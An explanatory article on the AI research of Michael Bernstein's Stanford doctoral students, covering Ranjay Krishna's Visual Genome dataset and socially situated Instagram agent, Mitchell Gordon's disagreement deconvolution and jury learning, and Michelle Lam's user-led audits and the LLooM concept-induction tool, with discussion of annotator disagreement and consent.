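# Michael Bernstein's doctoral students and their research on AI

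## Bernstein's lab, its doctoral alumni and Ranjay Krishna's work on learning from people

Michael Bernstein is a professor of computer science at Stanford University who works on human-computer interaction, the study of how people use computers and how to design computers for them. His lab began with crowdsourcing, which splits a job into small tasks that many people do online, usually for pay. Several of his doctoral students carried that work into artificial intelligence. Ranjay Krishna studied how machines can learn about images from people. Mitchell Gordon devised jury learning, which lets a developer state whose judgments should guide a classifier, a model that sorts inputs into categories. Michelle Lam builds tools for auditing and steering AI systems. Joon Sung Park now runs Simile, a company that builds AI “twins” of real consumers for businesses to survey, as Dina (2026) reported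 in *Simile raises $200M to survey AI ‘twins’ of real consumers*.

Bernstein earned his doctorate at MIT, advised by David Karger and Robert Miller. Crowd work is hard to build software on because it is slow and full of errors. His thesis, *Crowd-powered systems* (Bernstein, 2012), addresses this by breaking a task into simple steps whose results other people can check. Soylent, a word processor from the thesis, uses this method to shorten and proofread text. One group of workers marks passages that need attention, a second proposes changes, and a third rejects the bad ones.

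Bernstein joined Stanford in 2013 and later co-founded Simile with Park, for which he took leave in 2025-26. Stanford's computer science directory lists a partial leave from 1 October 2025 to 30 June 2026, but Bernstein wrote on his homepage that it would end in autumn 2026 and that he was still advising his research group. Whether he has since returned to teaching is unconfirmed.

### The doctoral alumni

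Bernstein lists ten doctoral alumni. Park is chief executive of Simile, Gordon an assistant professor at MIT and Krishna an assistant professor at the University of Washington. (Lam was not on the list in July 2026.) The other seven are spread across universities and companies, and for most of them the link to AI runs through crowds:

- Niloufar Salehi, an associate professor at UC Berkeley, worked on Dynamo, a platform for collective action by crowd workers, the workforce that labels much of AI's training data.
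- Chinmay Kulkarni, now at Microsoft AI, combined students' marking of each other's short answers with an algorithm's scores.
- Justin Cheng, a staff research scientist at Discord, built Flock, in which crowd workers and a learning algorithm produce a classifier between them.
- Ethan Fast, co-founder of Vcreate, built Iris, a conversational agent for complex tasks.
- Joy Kim, a senior research scientist at Adobe, organised crowds to write fiction through rounds of reflection and revision, work too open-ended for the software of the time.
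- Geza Kovacs, a senior research scientist at Google, studied whether productivity tools save time or only move it around, which touches AI least.
- Daniela Retelny Blum, a senior user-experience researcher at Instagram, was lead author on “flash teams”, groups of experts that software assembles on demand.

It is harder to establish how much of this is Bernstein's doing. Co-authored papers show that he worked on a project, but not whose idea it was. Thesis records name the formal advisers, and often there are two. Students give their own accounts in acknowledgements and interviews, where they have good reason to be generous. In his 2015 CV, Bernstein listed Scott Klemmer as co-adviser to Kulkarni, Jure Leskovec to Cheng and Melissa Valentine to Retelny. Stanford University's computer vision group also listed Krishna among its doctoral students, and Fei-Fei Li, who led the image dataset ImageNet,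 co-authored both of the Krishna projects described below.

### Visual Genome

Machine learning models of the kind Krishna worked on are trained and tested on examples labelled by people called annotators. Developers usually keep one answer per example as the correct one, called the ground-truth label, and often take the majority vote when annotators disagree. By 2015 this approach had worked very well for naming the objects in a picture, above all through ImageNet's 14 million labelled images. In *Research Statement*, Bernstein counts ImageNet's annual competition and Krishna's first large dataset among the projects that his crowdsourcing research helped to scale.

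That dataset, Visual Genome, was an attempt to collect the information that object labels leave out. *Visual Genome* (Krishna, Zhu and colleagues, 2016) gives the example of a photograph that a leading captioning model of the day described as two men standing next to an elephant. The caption left out where anything was and what either man was doing, and it would have fitted many other photographs. Object labels have the same weakness, since a photograph of a dog chasing a man would get the same labels as one of a man chasing a dog.

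Earlier datasets had shown that workers asked directly for the relationships in a picture give easy, common ones such as wearing(man, shirt). Krishna and colleagues found that people who describe a picture in ordinary language start with whatever is most striking and then describe the rest one part at a time. So they collected sentences first, then had workers derive the relationships from them.

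The first worker to see an image drew three boxes on it and wrote a short description of what was in each. In one of the paper's examples, the three descriptions were of a man jumping over a fire hydrant, a “yellow fire hydrant”, and a woman in shorts standing behind the man. Each later worker saw the existing descriptions most similar to their own and had to write something new, until the image had 50 descriptions. Software enforced this using BLEU, a machine translation score that measures how many short runs of words two sentences share, and rejected any description too similar to an earlier one for the same image. It also compared each description with the 100 most common in the whole dataset, to keep phrases like “sky is blue” from dominating.

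Another worker then picked out the objects in each description and drew a tight box around each one. The third sentence, for example, gives the woman, the shorts and the man. A further task added attributes and relationships. The attributes record that the hydrant is yellow and the woman is standing. The relationships, such as jumping over(man, fire hydrant) and behind(woman, man), connect objects in pairs. The order matters because the first object in the pair is the one jumping over or standing behind the second. Each description becomes a small graph with objects as its nodes.

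The team joined the small graphs into a scene graph, a single map of the whole picture. To do this, they had to know when two descriptions referred to the same object. If the area shared by two boxes was at least 0.8 of the total area they covered, the software proposed a merger, and workers confirmed that the boxes showed the same object. The hydrants in the first and second sentences become one node, and the graph records that the man is jumping over a yellow hydrant, which no single worker had written down.

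The team also had to merge different words for the same thing. They mapped every term to an entry in WordNet, a dictionary-like database that arranges word meanings in a hierarchy, so that "man" and "person" could be grouped under the broader concept. The automatic mapping sometimes chose the wrong meaning. For example, WordNet's most common sense of "table" is a set of data in rows and columns, but the tables in people's photographs are mostly furniture. The team wrote rules by hand for the worst cases and had workers choose among five candidate meanings for each term, without telling them which one the software had picked.

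Three workers checked each description, attribute, relationship and question, and the team kept it if at least two judged it factually correct. For objects, the team used a method based on rapid judgments that was roughly ten times as fast. The checks also removed vague or subjective entries, such as “room looks dirty”.

That last rule suits questions like the colour of a fire hydrant, which nobody disputes. But the team discarded honest differences of view along with the mistakes, so the dataset's ground truth consists of what people already agree on. Gordon's jury learning deals with labels for which honest disagreement shouldn't be discarded, such as whether a comment is toxic.

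The final dataset covers 108,077 images and, according to Stanford University, contains 5.4 million region descriptions, 3.8 million objects, 2.8 million attributes, 2.3 million relationships, and 1.7 million questions and answers. The journal version, *Visual Genome* (2017), reports that an average image has 35 objects, 26 attributes and 21 relationships. More than 33,000 people did the work on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks. It took six months, after fifteen months of experiments with the format. Krishna and colleagues designed the tasks to pay between $6 and $8 an hour for continuous work, a range that includes the US federal minimum wage of $7.25. They based this on an ethical standard for which they cited the Dynamo paper by Salehi, another student in the lab, who was helping crowd workers organise.

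*Scene Graph Prediction with Limited Labels*, a 2019 paper by Vincent Chen, Krishna, Bernstein and colleagues, described the relationships in Visual Genome as sparse and incomplete, even though 33,000 people had contributed to the dataset. Models could train only on the few kinds of relationship that had thousands of labels each. The paper proposed using a statistical model to infer labels for unlabelled images from as few as ten human examples per relationship. This produces more training data from the crowd's work, but a model trained this way can still recognize only the kinds of relationship for which people have supplied examples.

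### An agent that asks strangers

Krishna's later work at Stanford tried to do without a fixed dataset. People who post photographs online know a lot about what is in them, so a system could learn by asking them. The standard approach to choosing questions is active learning, in which a model requests labels for the examples that would teach it most. This assumes an oracle who will answer any question at any time, which people on social media will not do. In *Socially situated artificial intelligence enables learning from human interaction*, published in PNAS, Krishna, Lee and colleagues (2022) treated the choice of question as a problem with two goals, getting a useful answer and asking something people are willing to answer.

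They framed this as reinforcement learning, where a program learns by trial and error which actions bring reward. At each step the agent's situation has three parts: the state of the social environment (here a new photograph and the reply, if any, to the previous question), the record of all past exchanges, and the vision model in its current condition. The agent posts a question. Whatever comes back joins the record, the vision model trains on the enlarged record, and the agent faces the next photograph with a slightly different model. Its policy, the rule that picks the question, aims at the highest expected total of a combined reward:

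reward = α × (interaction reward) + (1 − α) × (knowledge reward), with α between 0 and 1.

The knowledge reward is the vision model's uncertainty. A model that has not learned to recognise deer is highly uncertain about a photograph of one, so a question about the animal scores highly. After enough answers, the uncertainty falls and the agent asks about something else. The interaction reward comes from a second model, trained on the agent's own history, that estimates whether a question about a particular photograph will get an informative reply. Unanswered questions serve as negative examples, so nobody has to rate the agent's behaviour. When α is zero, the interaction reward drops out, leaving ordinary active learning.

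There are so many possible English sentences that an agent exploring them at random will post nonsense and lose its audience long before it learns anything. So the team first trained a network to compress realistic questions into a much smaller space. The policy picks a point in that space, and a decoder, which stays frozen during deployment, turns the point into words.

Krishna and colleagues tested the full agent on Instagram for eight months alongside three others: one with only the knowledge reward (active learning), one with only the interaction reward, and a baseline with both rewards but without the compressed question space. The full agent asked 236,000 questions and received about 70,000 answers, and its rate of informative replies rose from 22% to 33%. The rate reached 37% when people rewrote the questions to attract more replies, so the agent came close to human skill at this narrow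 task. The baseline became incoherent, and the researchers halted it when its rate had dropped to 6%. The active-learning agent asked questions such as whether some tools suited a left-handed or a right-handed person, and its rate fell to 12.3%. The agent with only the interaction reward got the most replies by repeatedly asking about colours and the time of day, but its vision model learned almost nothing useful.

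In the abstract, Krishna and colleagues reported a 112% improvement at recognising new visual information and a 25.6% advantage over active learning. Both percentages are relative. On a test set of about 50,000 questions, the full agent's model reached 39.44% accuracy against 31.4% for active learning, a gap of eight percentage points. The two did about equally well when given the same number of answers. The full agent's advantage came from getting more than twice as many answers from fewer questions. This supports the central claim about willingness to reply, but gives no reason to think that the social agent's individual questions taught the model more.

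The experiment has two other limitations. The agent became popular partly by asking fewer hard questions. Over the eight months, it asked more about materials and colours, and less about what people were doing, how many things there were, and why. A system that learns only what strangers will happily tell it may learn a lot about some subjects and little about others. The experiment also relied on paid Mechanical Turk workers to supply the test answers and screen every question before it went out, so each free answer on Instagram still depended on some paid labour.

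### Did the people who answered consent?

An agent commented on the photographs of Instagram users who had not signed up for the study, and their replies became training data. Krishna and colleagues discuss this in the paper. Stanford's ethics board approved the study under an expedited review. The agent contacted only people whose posts were public, and every question opened with the line “We are a computer science research project.” Forty-eight hours later, each person received a direct message explaining that answers would help an AI agent recognise things in images, with an address for anyone who wanted their response left out. The team decided not to release users' photographs because they might contain private information.

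Telling people afterward and letting them withdraw is weaker than getting their consent in advance. The opening line also did not disclose that a machine had composed the question; people learned of an AI agent from the later message. A fuller introduction would probably have lost few replies, since the researchers found no statistically significant difference in response rate when they identified the questioner as an AI agent. They offered this as evidence that people weren't replying out of novelty or a wish to help science, but it also removes the best practical excuse for disclosing less at the start.

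An ethics board of this kind looks at risks to the individuals in a study. It is less suited to judging what would happen to a photo-sharing site if a hundred companies ran such agents on it without screeners or follow-up messages. Bernstein had worked on this problem. In a 2021 paper, also in Stanford University's profile, he and colleagues described a Stanford review board that requires researchers to address their project's risks to society before they can receive grant money.

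### Krishna since Stanford

Krishna is now an assistant professor at the University of Washington's Allen School, where he co-directs the RAIVN lab. He also directs the PRIOR team at the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), a non-profit research institute in Seattle, according to a University of Washington (2026) notice. The team's Molmo2 is a family of models that take images, video and text as input. The paper's full title, as given in *Jae Sung (James) Park*, describes the models as having open weights and open data. (This Park is a Washington doctoral student whom Krishna co-advises, not the founder of Simile.) The team built MolmoWeb on top of Molmo2. It is an agent that carries out tasks in a web browser, and Ai2's *PRIOR* page reports that it achieved the best results yet among open-weight models on four major benchmarks. MolmoAct plans a robot's movements by turning spoken or written instructions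 into points in three-dimensional space.

Grounding, the tying of words to particular places in a picture, is the clearest inheritance from Visual Genome. In 2016, workers did this by drawing boxes around objects such as a hydrant. Molmo2 extends grounding to video, and MolmoAct extends it to the path of a robot arm. Publishing the data along with the model also continues the practice of Visual Genome, which was public from the start. The Stanford team used people's descriptions to produce scene graphs, and a 2026 paper listed on a copy of Krishna's homepage, *Ranjay Krishna*, now uses scene graphs to generate training data.

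The social side of Krishna's Stanford research is harder to find in the team's featured projects. MolmoWeb and MolmoAct act on web pages and physical objects, respectively, and succeed if they complete the task, whereas the 2022 agent also had to work out what a stranger would tolerate.

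## Mitchell Gordon: whose judgments a classifier should follow

Krishna's team could leave subjective descriptions out of Visual Genome, but a site that moderates comments has to leave a remark up or take it down even when readers disagree over whether it is an insult or a joke. In his doctoral research at Stanford, Mitchell Gordon developed a way to measure how many people such decisions would displease, and then a way for developers to choose whose judgments their classifier follows. Gordon (2023) combined the two in his thesis, *Human-AI interaction under societal disagreement*, which Bernstein supervised with James Landay, another Stanford computer scientist.

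### Scoring a classifier against individuals

*The Disagreement Deconvolution* (Gordon, Zhou and colleagues, 2021) introduced a way to account for disagreement among annotators when evaluating a classifier. The usual test treats the majority's label as the ground truth. If six of ten annotators call a comment toxic, a classifier that flags it is scored as fully correct, even though four disagree.

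Some of the four may not really hold the opposite view. Annotators misread comments, click the wrong button or answer differently on another day. So the method looks for each annotator's primary label, the one that person would give most often if they labelled the same item many times with no memory of their earlier answers. To estimate how often people depart from it, the team used cases in which one annotator had labelled the same item twice. If p is the chance that an answer departs from the primary label, two answers to a yes-or-no question conflict when exactly one of them departs. The rate of self-disagreement, r, is therefore:

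r = 2p(1 − p), which gives p = (1 − √(1 − 2r)) / 2

The main test used 1.8 million online comments from Jigsaw, a Google unit, with 100,696 of these repeat annotations. People waver more over contested comments, so the team sorted comments by how evenly annotators had split and estimated p separately for each group. Where 55 to 60% had voted toxic, annotators contradicted themselves 29.1% of the time, which puts p at about 0.176. The method then takes the noise out of the vote, treating any negative result as zero:

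corrected share = (observed share − p) / (1 − 2p)

For the comment with six votes against four, this gives about 65% toxic and 35% not toxic. The comment is less contested than in the raw vote, but about a third of annotators would still object to flagging it. Finally, the team drew ten labels for each comment from the corrected shares and scored the classifier's single prediction against all ten.

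The main result is measured in ROC AUC, the chance that a classifier scores a randomly chosen toxic comment above a randomly chosen non-toxic one. Random guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect ranking scores 1. The best published model on the Jigsaw task had reached 0.95 against majority labels. Gordon and colleagues built an "oracle" that always returns the majority label, which makes it perfect on the usual test, but it scored only 0.73 against individuals' judgments. The 0.95 and 0.73 come from different classifiers, but a real model that the team trained showed a similar drop, from 0.973 against majority labels to 0.726 against individuals' judgments.

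Much of the loss comes from comments that only a minority finds toxic. The oracle identified 49% of individual toxic judgments, because the rest were about comments that the majority did not find toxic. More training on majority labels would not recover those judgments.

The oracle's score of 0.73 is the highest possible only for classifiers that answer yes or no, though Gordon and colleagues present it as the limit for any classifier. ROC AUC measures how well a model ranks comments, so a model that scored each comment by the share of people it offends would do better. The team justifies the stricter yes-or-no test by arguing that a platform must eventually remove or keep each comment, however finely the model ranks them.

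The same oracle did much better on tasks where people mostly agree. Its accuracy was 91.1% at recognising objects in images and 99.7% at telling apart the senses of a word, but 62.6% at judging whether articles were credible. The noise correction is less certain. The team checked it on 577 comments that at least one annotator had labelled three or more times, taking each of those annotators' most frequent answer as their primary label. The correction closed only 35.5% of the gap between the ROC AUC and the value computed from those labels.

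The measure also gives every annotator an equal vote. Gordon and colleagues acknowledged that a developer can therefore raise the score most by matching the largest group's judgments. Their next project let the developer decide how much each group should count.

### How jury learning works

In *Jury Learning* (2022), Gordon, Michelle Lam, Joon Sung Park, Patel and colleagues trained a model to predict how each annotator in a dataset would rate a comment that none of them had seen. In the dataset, 17,280 annotators had rated 107,620 social media comments from 0 (not toxic) to 4 (extremely toxic). Each comment had five ratings, and each annotator had rated at least 20 comments and answered questions about their gender, race, politics and other characteristics. When a rating of 1 or more counted as toxic, annotators disagreed with each other 35.9% of the time.

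A developer first sets the jury composition, usually for twelve seats. The developer can assign a seat to a juror with one characteristic, such as a conservative, to one with several, such as a Black LGBTQ+ woman, or to a particular annotator. The composition can change with the subject, so that a comment about women's rights goes to a jury with more women.

The model predicts how an annotator would rate a comment much as a recommender system predicts how a viewer would rate a film. But every comment is new, so the model has no earlier ratings of it and must work from the text. A language model called BERTweet turns the comment into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its content. The system also learns an embedding for each annotator and for each group the annotator belongs to. The group embeddings pool the ratings of all members, which helps the model make predictions for people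 who rated only 20 comments. The annotator embedding captures how one person differs from those groups. A recommender network combines these embeddings into a predicted rating and can learn, for example, that some kinds of annotators react strongly to particular kinds of comments.

Many different sets of twelve people could fill the same seats, so the system draws 100 juries at random, averages the predicted ratings within each, and takes the median of the 100 averages as the verdict. A few badly predicted jurors have little effect on the median, although an error that affects most jurors would still affect it. The developer can also see what share of the juries would have ruled the other way.

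Gordon and colleagues tested the individual predictions on 5,000 new comments, measuring mean absolute error (MAE), the average gap between predicted and actual ratings. A standard classifier, which predicts one rating per comment for everybody, had an MAE of 0.90. Adding only group information reduced it to 0.81, and the full jury learning model reached 0.61. The standard classifier's error was 35% higher for Black annotators (1.12) than for Asian annotators (0.83). With jury learning, the errors were 0.65 for Black annotators and 0.62 for Asian annotators.

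An error of 0.61 is still large on a scale of 0 to 4 where the threshold for toxicity is 1. Averaging over a jury cancels some of it. On 550 comments that ten people had rated, the model's MAE for the group's average was 0.27, against 0.41 for the standard classifier. The raters were ordinary annotators from the dataset, not a specially chosen mix. The model did better because it used information about which ten people had voted, which matters a lot in so small a group.

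### What it would take to change the verdict

The system can also search for a counterfactual jury, the smallest change of composition that reverses a decision. Let n₁, n₂ and so on be the number of seats held by each group, and s₁, s₂ and so on the predicted ratings. The jury's average is:

v = (n₁s₁ + n₂s₂ + …) / 12

The comment counts as toxic if v is above 1. The search looks for new seat numbers m₁, m₂ and so on that minimise

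(n₁ − m₁)² + (n₂ − m₂)² + …

while still adding up to 12, with none below zero, and putting the new average on the other side of the threshold.

Take an invented jury with six members predicted to rate a comment at 0.8 and six at 1.4. The average is 1.1, so the comment is toxic. Giving one more seat to the lenient group lowers the average to 1.05, which changes nothing. With a second seat, the average is (8 × 0.8 + 4 × 1.4) / 12 = 1.0, which is no longer above 1, and the verdict flips. (In their experiments, Gordon and colleagues counted a score of exactly 1 as toxic, and under that rule the change would take a third seat.)

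A developer can see from this that the decision depends on two of the twelve seats. But moving those seats shifts the average by only 0.1, well below the model's typical error of 0.27 for a group of ten. A close verdict may therefore depend as much on prediction error as on who sat on the jury.

### The juries that moderators chose

The team asked 18 moderators from Discord and Reddit to read sample comments and then each choose a twelve-person jury for an imaginary platform. The analysis covers 16 of these juries because two moderators had used the category "Other" to mean "anyone". In the original dataset, the average "jury" behind a label was 74% White. The moderators' juries had 2.9 times as many non-White members, so about three-quarters of their members were non-White. They also had 31.5 times as many non-binary members, though the original dataset had very few. Thirteen moderators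 said they aimed for diversity or equal representation, and ten gave priority to groups that the sample comments attacked.

These juries reversed 13.6% of the standard classifier's decisions (rounded to 14% in the abstract). Annotators had disagreed more about the comments with reversed decisions (46.4% of the time) than about the rest (37.2%), so the changes were mostly to decisions where the choice of jury ought to matter.

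The study doesn't show how much of that 13.6% came from the moderators' choices, because it compared their juries with a different model and had no control jury with the dataset's original mix of people. Switching models alone would probably have changed some decisions. The form also listed seven racial categories, which may have led people to give a seat to each. All the participants were under 35, and no real community lived with the results, so it is unknown whether members would have preferred the new decisions.

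### Objections to predicted juries

Jury learning gives a lot of power to whoever chooses the jurors. A developer could leave out the people a policy affects most, and Gordon and colleagues accept that a jury of racists would produce a racist classifier. They reply that majority voting also has a jury, but one that nobody chose deliberately. Munir, Mah and colleagues (2026) similarly argue that who annotates the data shapes what a model later treats as normal. Gordon and colleagues want platforms to publish their juries and let the public try out alternatives, so that people can challenge a jury's composition much as lawyers can contest the removal of jurors in American courts.

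That is a good reply to anyone who thinks majority voting is neutral, but it helps less in deciding when a developer may overrule the jury. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026) distinguishes annotators who only stand in for the designer from those whose judgments are evidence of what a community believes. The designer can correct the first group freely but has a reason to accept unwelcome answers from the second. Jury learning allows either use, but a developer who keeps changing the jury's makeup until the verdicts look right doesn't learn what the community believes.

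Another worry is that demographic categories predict people's views poorly. *The Perspectivist Paradigm Shift* (Fleisig, Blodgett and colleagues, 2024) reviewed studies in which race helped predict judgments of hate speech but gender and education did not. People's social media use and whether they thought toxic content was a problem also helped a great deal. Gordon and colleagues answer that their system models individuals, shows how much members of a group differ, and lets developers pick jurors by name.

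Their results support modelling individuals more than choosing jurors by group. Group information reduced the error by 0.09, and information about the individual annotator reduced it by a further 0.20. Most of the improvement therefore came from information that a seat marked "woman" or "conservative" doesn't specify. Such a seat still ensures that a member of the group is on the jury, which may matter for legitimacy even when group membership predicts little. But a developer who wants a certain point of view on the jury would do better to select for that view directly.

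Predicted jurors also never talk to each other. In a real jury, someone who doesn't know a slur can learn what it means from someone who does. Gordon and colleagues say they borrowed only jury selection and voting, and point out that discussion can push groups to extremes. That is a fair defence of the metaphor, but it means the system predicts people's first reactions, whereas a real jury's verdict gets much of its authority from the jurors' considered judgment.

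The jurors don't agree to serve, either. Someone paid to rate 20 comments may have their votes predicted on thousands more, for platforms they have never heard of. Gordon and colleagues treat this mainly as a privacy problem. They warn that attackers might recover details such as a juror's sexual orientation, and suggest telling annotators about the risk and using techniques that hide any one person's data. Fleisig and colleagues add that collecting more data from minorities may burden them without giving them a better service in return. Asking permission is practical at a small scale. In the study behind *PERSONAJUDGE* (2026), a system for simulating individual evaluators, 32 professional annotators gave informed consent and could withdraw at any time. With a public dataset of 17,280 people, someone would have to ask them afterward or when they first sign up.

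### Pluralistic alignment

A comment classifier has only two possible answers, while a chatbot can discuss a contested question at length. Gordon was one of the authors of *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment*, a position paper at the 2024 International Conference on Machine Learning, according to the bibliography *Mitchell L. Gordon*. Pluralistic alignment means designing AI to serve people whose values differ, instead of fitting it to one averaged set of preferences. The paper defines three versions, which a question such as whether it is wrong to eat meat can illustrate:

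- **Overton pluralism:** the model sets out the range of reasonable answers in a single response. The name comes from the "Overton window", the range of views that a society treats as acceptable.
- **Steerable pluralism:** the model can answer faithfully from a particular perspective when someone asks it to, such as that of a committed vegetarian.
- **Distributional pluralism:** over many responses, the model gives each answer about as often as a chosen population would. If 20% of that population thinks eating meat is wrong, so do about 20% of the responses.

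Jury learning comes closest to steerable pluralism, since the developer chooses the perspective and the system predicts the verdict from that perspective. Overton pluralism suits a chatbot better than a moderation system, because a chatbot can give a balanced account of the arguments, while a moderation system has to either keep or remove the comment. Distributional pluralism is useful for estimating what a population thinks, but a site that removed identical comments 60% of the time would seem arbitrary.

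### Gordon at MIT, and research on disagreement in 2026

MIT AeroAstro's *MIT Schwarzman College of Computing welcomes 11 new faculty for 2025* includes Gordon's appointment at MIT. Gordon's homepage also lists a position as a member of technical staff at OpenAI.

In *Alignment has a Fantasia Problem* (Jo, De Simone and colleagues, 2026), Gordon and MIT colleagues argue that people often turn to an AI assistant while their goals are still vague, and that the assistant cuts their thinking short by going straight to a finished product. For example, someone who wants to work out what they think about a subject gets a complete essay, and then either spends time revising it or settles for something worse than they would have reached alone. The title refers to the Disney film in which an enchanted broom carries out its orders too well. The position paper proposes a research agenda in which researchers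 train and evaluate models on how the models divide the thinking with the user.

The argument also creates a difficulty for Gordon's earlier work. The disagreement deconvolution (2021) assumes that each annotator has a stable primary label beneath the noise, and jury learning predicts a juror's rating as if the opinion already existed. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) questions this assumption for reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains language models on people's choices between answers. It draws on decades of psychology experiments in which people often formed a preference only when asked, and changes in wording or order altered the result. If annotators also form opinions this way, some of what the disagreement deconvolution removes as noise is a person weighing real considerations differently on different days.

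People often change their judgments when asked the same question again. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) describes an experiment in which ten people compared the same pairs of chatbot answers twice, three days apart, and preferred the same answer 68% of the time. They were more consistent when they had first called one answer much better (73.9%) than when they had called it slightly better (58.6%). The experiment included only 75 comparisons, but *Beyond Consensus*, a 2026 review by Xu and Jurgens, cites a larger study in which annotators were inconsistent about a quarter of the time across four language tasks.

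Reflection doesn't necessarily make people agree more, either. The experiment in *Activating the Annotator* (2026) prompted some annotators to draw on their lived experience. In 50.8% of their explanations, they appealed to a personal episode, a group they belonged to or a pattern of speech they recognised, compared with 20.8% in the control group. They were about as likely as the control group to commit to a single reading (70.8% against 64.2%), and their readings diverged more. A jury of people who had thought harder about the comments might therefore disagree more without being less confident.

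Other disagreements have nothing to do with values. *ToxiREX* (2026), a dataset about toxic comments in context, sorts its annotators' disagreements by cause. Some were errors. In others, both answers were correct, or the annotators differed because they had already answered an earlier question differently. The causes were often hard to separate. A jury model that treats every difference as a point of view would learn some of the errors as if they were opinions.

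Xu and Jurgens reviewed more than 110 works on annotator disagreement and placed jury learning among methods that represent each annotator by an embedding. These methods can handle thousands of annotators who each labelled only a few items. Newer methods increasingly predict the full distribution of opinions on an item. Few model the ambiguity of the text or the wording of the task, though both cause disagreement. Evidence that demographic information helps is still mixed. Xu and Jurgens also found that researchers usually report how errors differ between groups without saying what a fair result would be.

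## Michelle Lam: tools for auditing and steering AI systems

Michelle Lam was a doctoral student at Stanford in late 2025, according to Lam's Bluesky profile, and still listed Stanford as an affiliation on a conference paper in April 2026. Bernstein had not added Lam to the lab's alumni list by July, and it is unconfirmed whether Lam has since graduated.

In the first year of the doctorate, Lam aimed to let everyday users reshape the systems they deal with, according to the Stanford CCSRE profile *Michelle Lam*. Jury learning, which Lam helped to build, instead lets developers reshape a system by choosing the jurors. Another project from 2022 used the same kind of prediction to help users check a classifier for themselves.

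### Audits led by users

An algorithm audit systematically tests a deployed system for harm or bias. Auditors usually can't see inside the system, so they feed it many inputs and study the outputs. Most auditors are experts, who can miss problems that ordinary users notice quickly. *Understanding Practices, Challenges, and Opportunities for User-Engaged Algorithm Auditing in Industry Practice* (2022) explains that experts may lack the cultural knowledge to recognise a harm, and that some harms appear only when people use a system in a particular setting.

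A user who suspects that a comment filter treats some group unfairly has to show a pattern, which could mean labelling thousands of comments. *End-User Audits* (Lam, Gordon and colleagues, 2022) reduced that work with a model of individual annotators like the one in jury learning. The user rates a small sample of comments, and the model predicts how that user would rate the rest. The paper's tool, IndieLabel, shows the topics on which the filter differs most from the predicted ratings. The user reads the comments that account for these differences, picks out those that support the suspicion, and writes a report.

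If a gay user's ratings suggest that they see nothing toxic in a slur that gay people have reclaimed, the tool might find hundreds of comments that the classifier flags but the user would probably accept. Reading these comments is essential because, as in jury learning, some of the predictions about what the user would accept will be wrong.

In the study, 17 people without technical backgrounds audited Perspective API, a widely used classifier that scores comments for toxicity. They found the problems experts already knew about and others nobody had reported, according to Stanford HAI, the university's institute for human-centred AI. Perspective missed veiled hate that reinforces stigma and flagged slurs that marginalised communities had reclaimed.

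That is good evidence that lay people can find things worth investigating, but weaker evidence of how common the problems are, since each audit starts from one person's opinions. When a user disagrees with a classifier, the cause may also be honest disagreement among people, of the kind Gordon studied, in which case a "fix" for one user would make the classifier worse for another.

An audit also doesn't oblige anyone to fix the problems it finds. Companies have sometimes changed or abandoned an algorithm after users investigated it, and lawmakers have proposed new policies, according to *Participation and Division of Labor in User-Driven Algorithm Audits* (2023). But users had organised those campaigns themselves, and a tool can't supply the public attention that makes a company respond. *Why am I seeing this* (2024), which describes a tool for auditing online recommendations, treats pressure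 from users as a complement to regulation. That seems right, because a well-documented report is more useful to a regulator or journalist than a complaint, but a company can still ignore it if neither takes an interest.

Lam, Pan and colleagues announced a public prototype, built with the AI Risk and Vulnerability Alliance, in *Anyone Can Audit! Users Can Lead Their Own Algorithmic Audits with IndieLabel*. Finding the right auditors is still difficult. According to *Whose Knowledge Counts?* (2026), a study with educators in Hawai'i, companies that want users to audit their systems tend to recruit from crowdwork platforms, which may not produce the best results.

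### How LLooM finds concepts in text

Anyone who reads a few hundred misclassified comments also has to work out what they have in common. Analysts often use a topic model, which groups texts by their wording and describes each group with keywords. For a set of posts about feminism, one topic model produced the keywords "women, power, female", which don't tell an analyst what people were saying about women in power. In *Concept Induction* (2024), Lam, Teoh and colleagues proposed a system called LLooM, which uses a language model to identify named concepts in the texts, each with an explicit test for whether a text fits it.

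Take four invented comments about a new bus lane:

- A: "It adds ten minutes to my drive, and nobody asked us."
- B: "They held the public meeting at 2 pm on a Tuesday."
- C: "My mother finally gets to her clinic on time."
- D: "The council signed the contract before we'd even heard of it."

**Distill.** The language model picks out relevant quotations and condenses each comment into a few bullet points. Analysts can skip the quotation step for short texts. Comment A becomes "bus lane makes the drive longer" and "nobody consulted residents about the lane".

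In the **cluster** step, LLooM separates the bullet points from their comments and pools them. It turns each into an embedding and groups those that are close together. The second half of A can then join B and D, while the first half goes elsewhere. A bullet point unlike any other can stay ungrouped.

In the **Synthesize** step, GPT-4 looks for patterns that connect some of the items in a group, since a label that fit them all would tend to be vague. For each pattern it writes a short name and a test question. Here the name might be "Exclusion from decisions" and the question "Does the text complain that officials decided something without involving the people affected?"

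In the **Score** step, the model answers that question for every comment in the dataset, including any not used to form the concept. It chooses one of five answers, from "strongly agree" (a score of 1) to "strongly disagree" (0), and the analyst sets the minimum score that counts as a match. D would probably get "strongly agree". B only implies that the meeting shut people out, so it might get "agree" and miss the strict threshold that Lam and colleagues used in their comparisons.

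LLooM can then run again on comments that matched no concepts, such as C, or matched only concepts covering at least half the dataset. An analyst can also give LLooM a theme to look for, edit a concept's test, or write a new concept and have LLooM score every text against it. A run cost $1.44 and took 13.7 minutes on average, and scoring accounted for about 80% of the cost.

Lam and colleagues compared LLooM with BERTopic, a leading topic model, on four datasets. On average, LLooM's concepts covered 93% of the texts, compared with 77.7% for BERTopic's topics. One dataset contained 496 posts about feminism from the collection of toxicity ratings Gordon had used for jury learning. In these posts, LLooM found attitudes that keywords had missed, such as men's sense of unfair treatment, but it covered only half of BERTopic's topics, missing some such as pay, patriarchy, and sex and marriage. An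 analyst who wants a full inventory of subjects would benefit from running both.

A harder test used summaries of US congressional bills that people had sorted by topic. LLooM recovered 74% of the human topics, compared with 56% for GPT-4 Turbo working directly from the documents and 29% for BERTopic. On Wikipedia articles, LLooM did no better than GPT-4, possibly because the articles and their labels were in GPT-4's training data. LLooM's advantage was clearest on specific concepts. In a set of artificial documents about politics, it recovered 71% of them and GPT-4 Turbo recovered 55%, while both found 98% of the general concepts.

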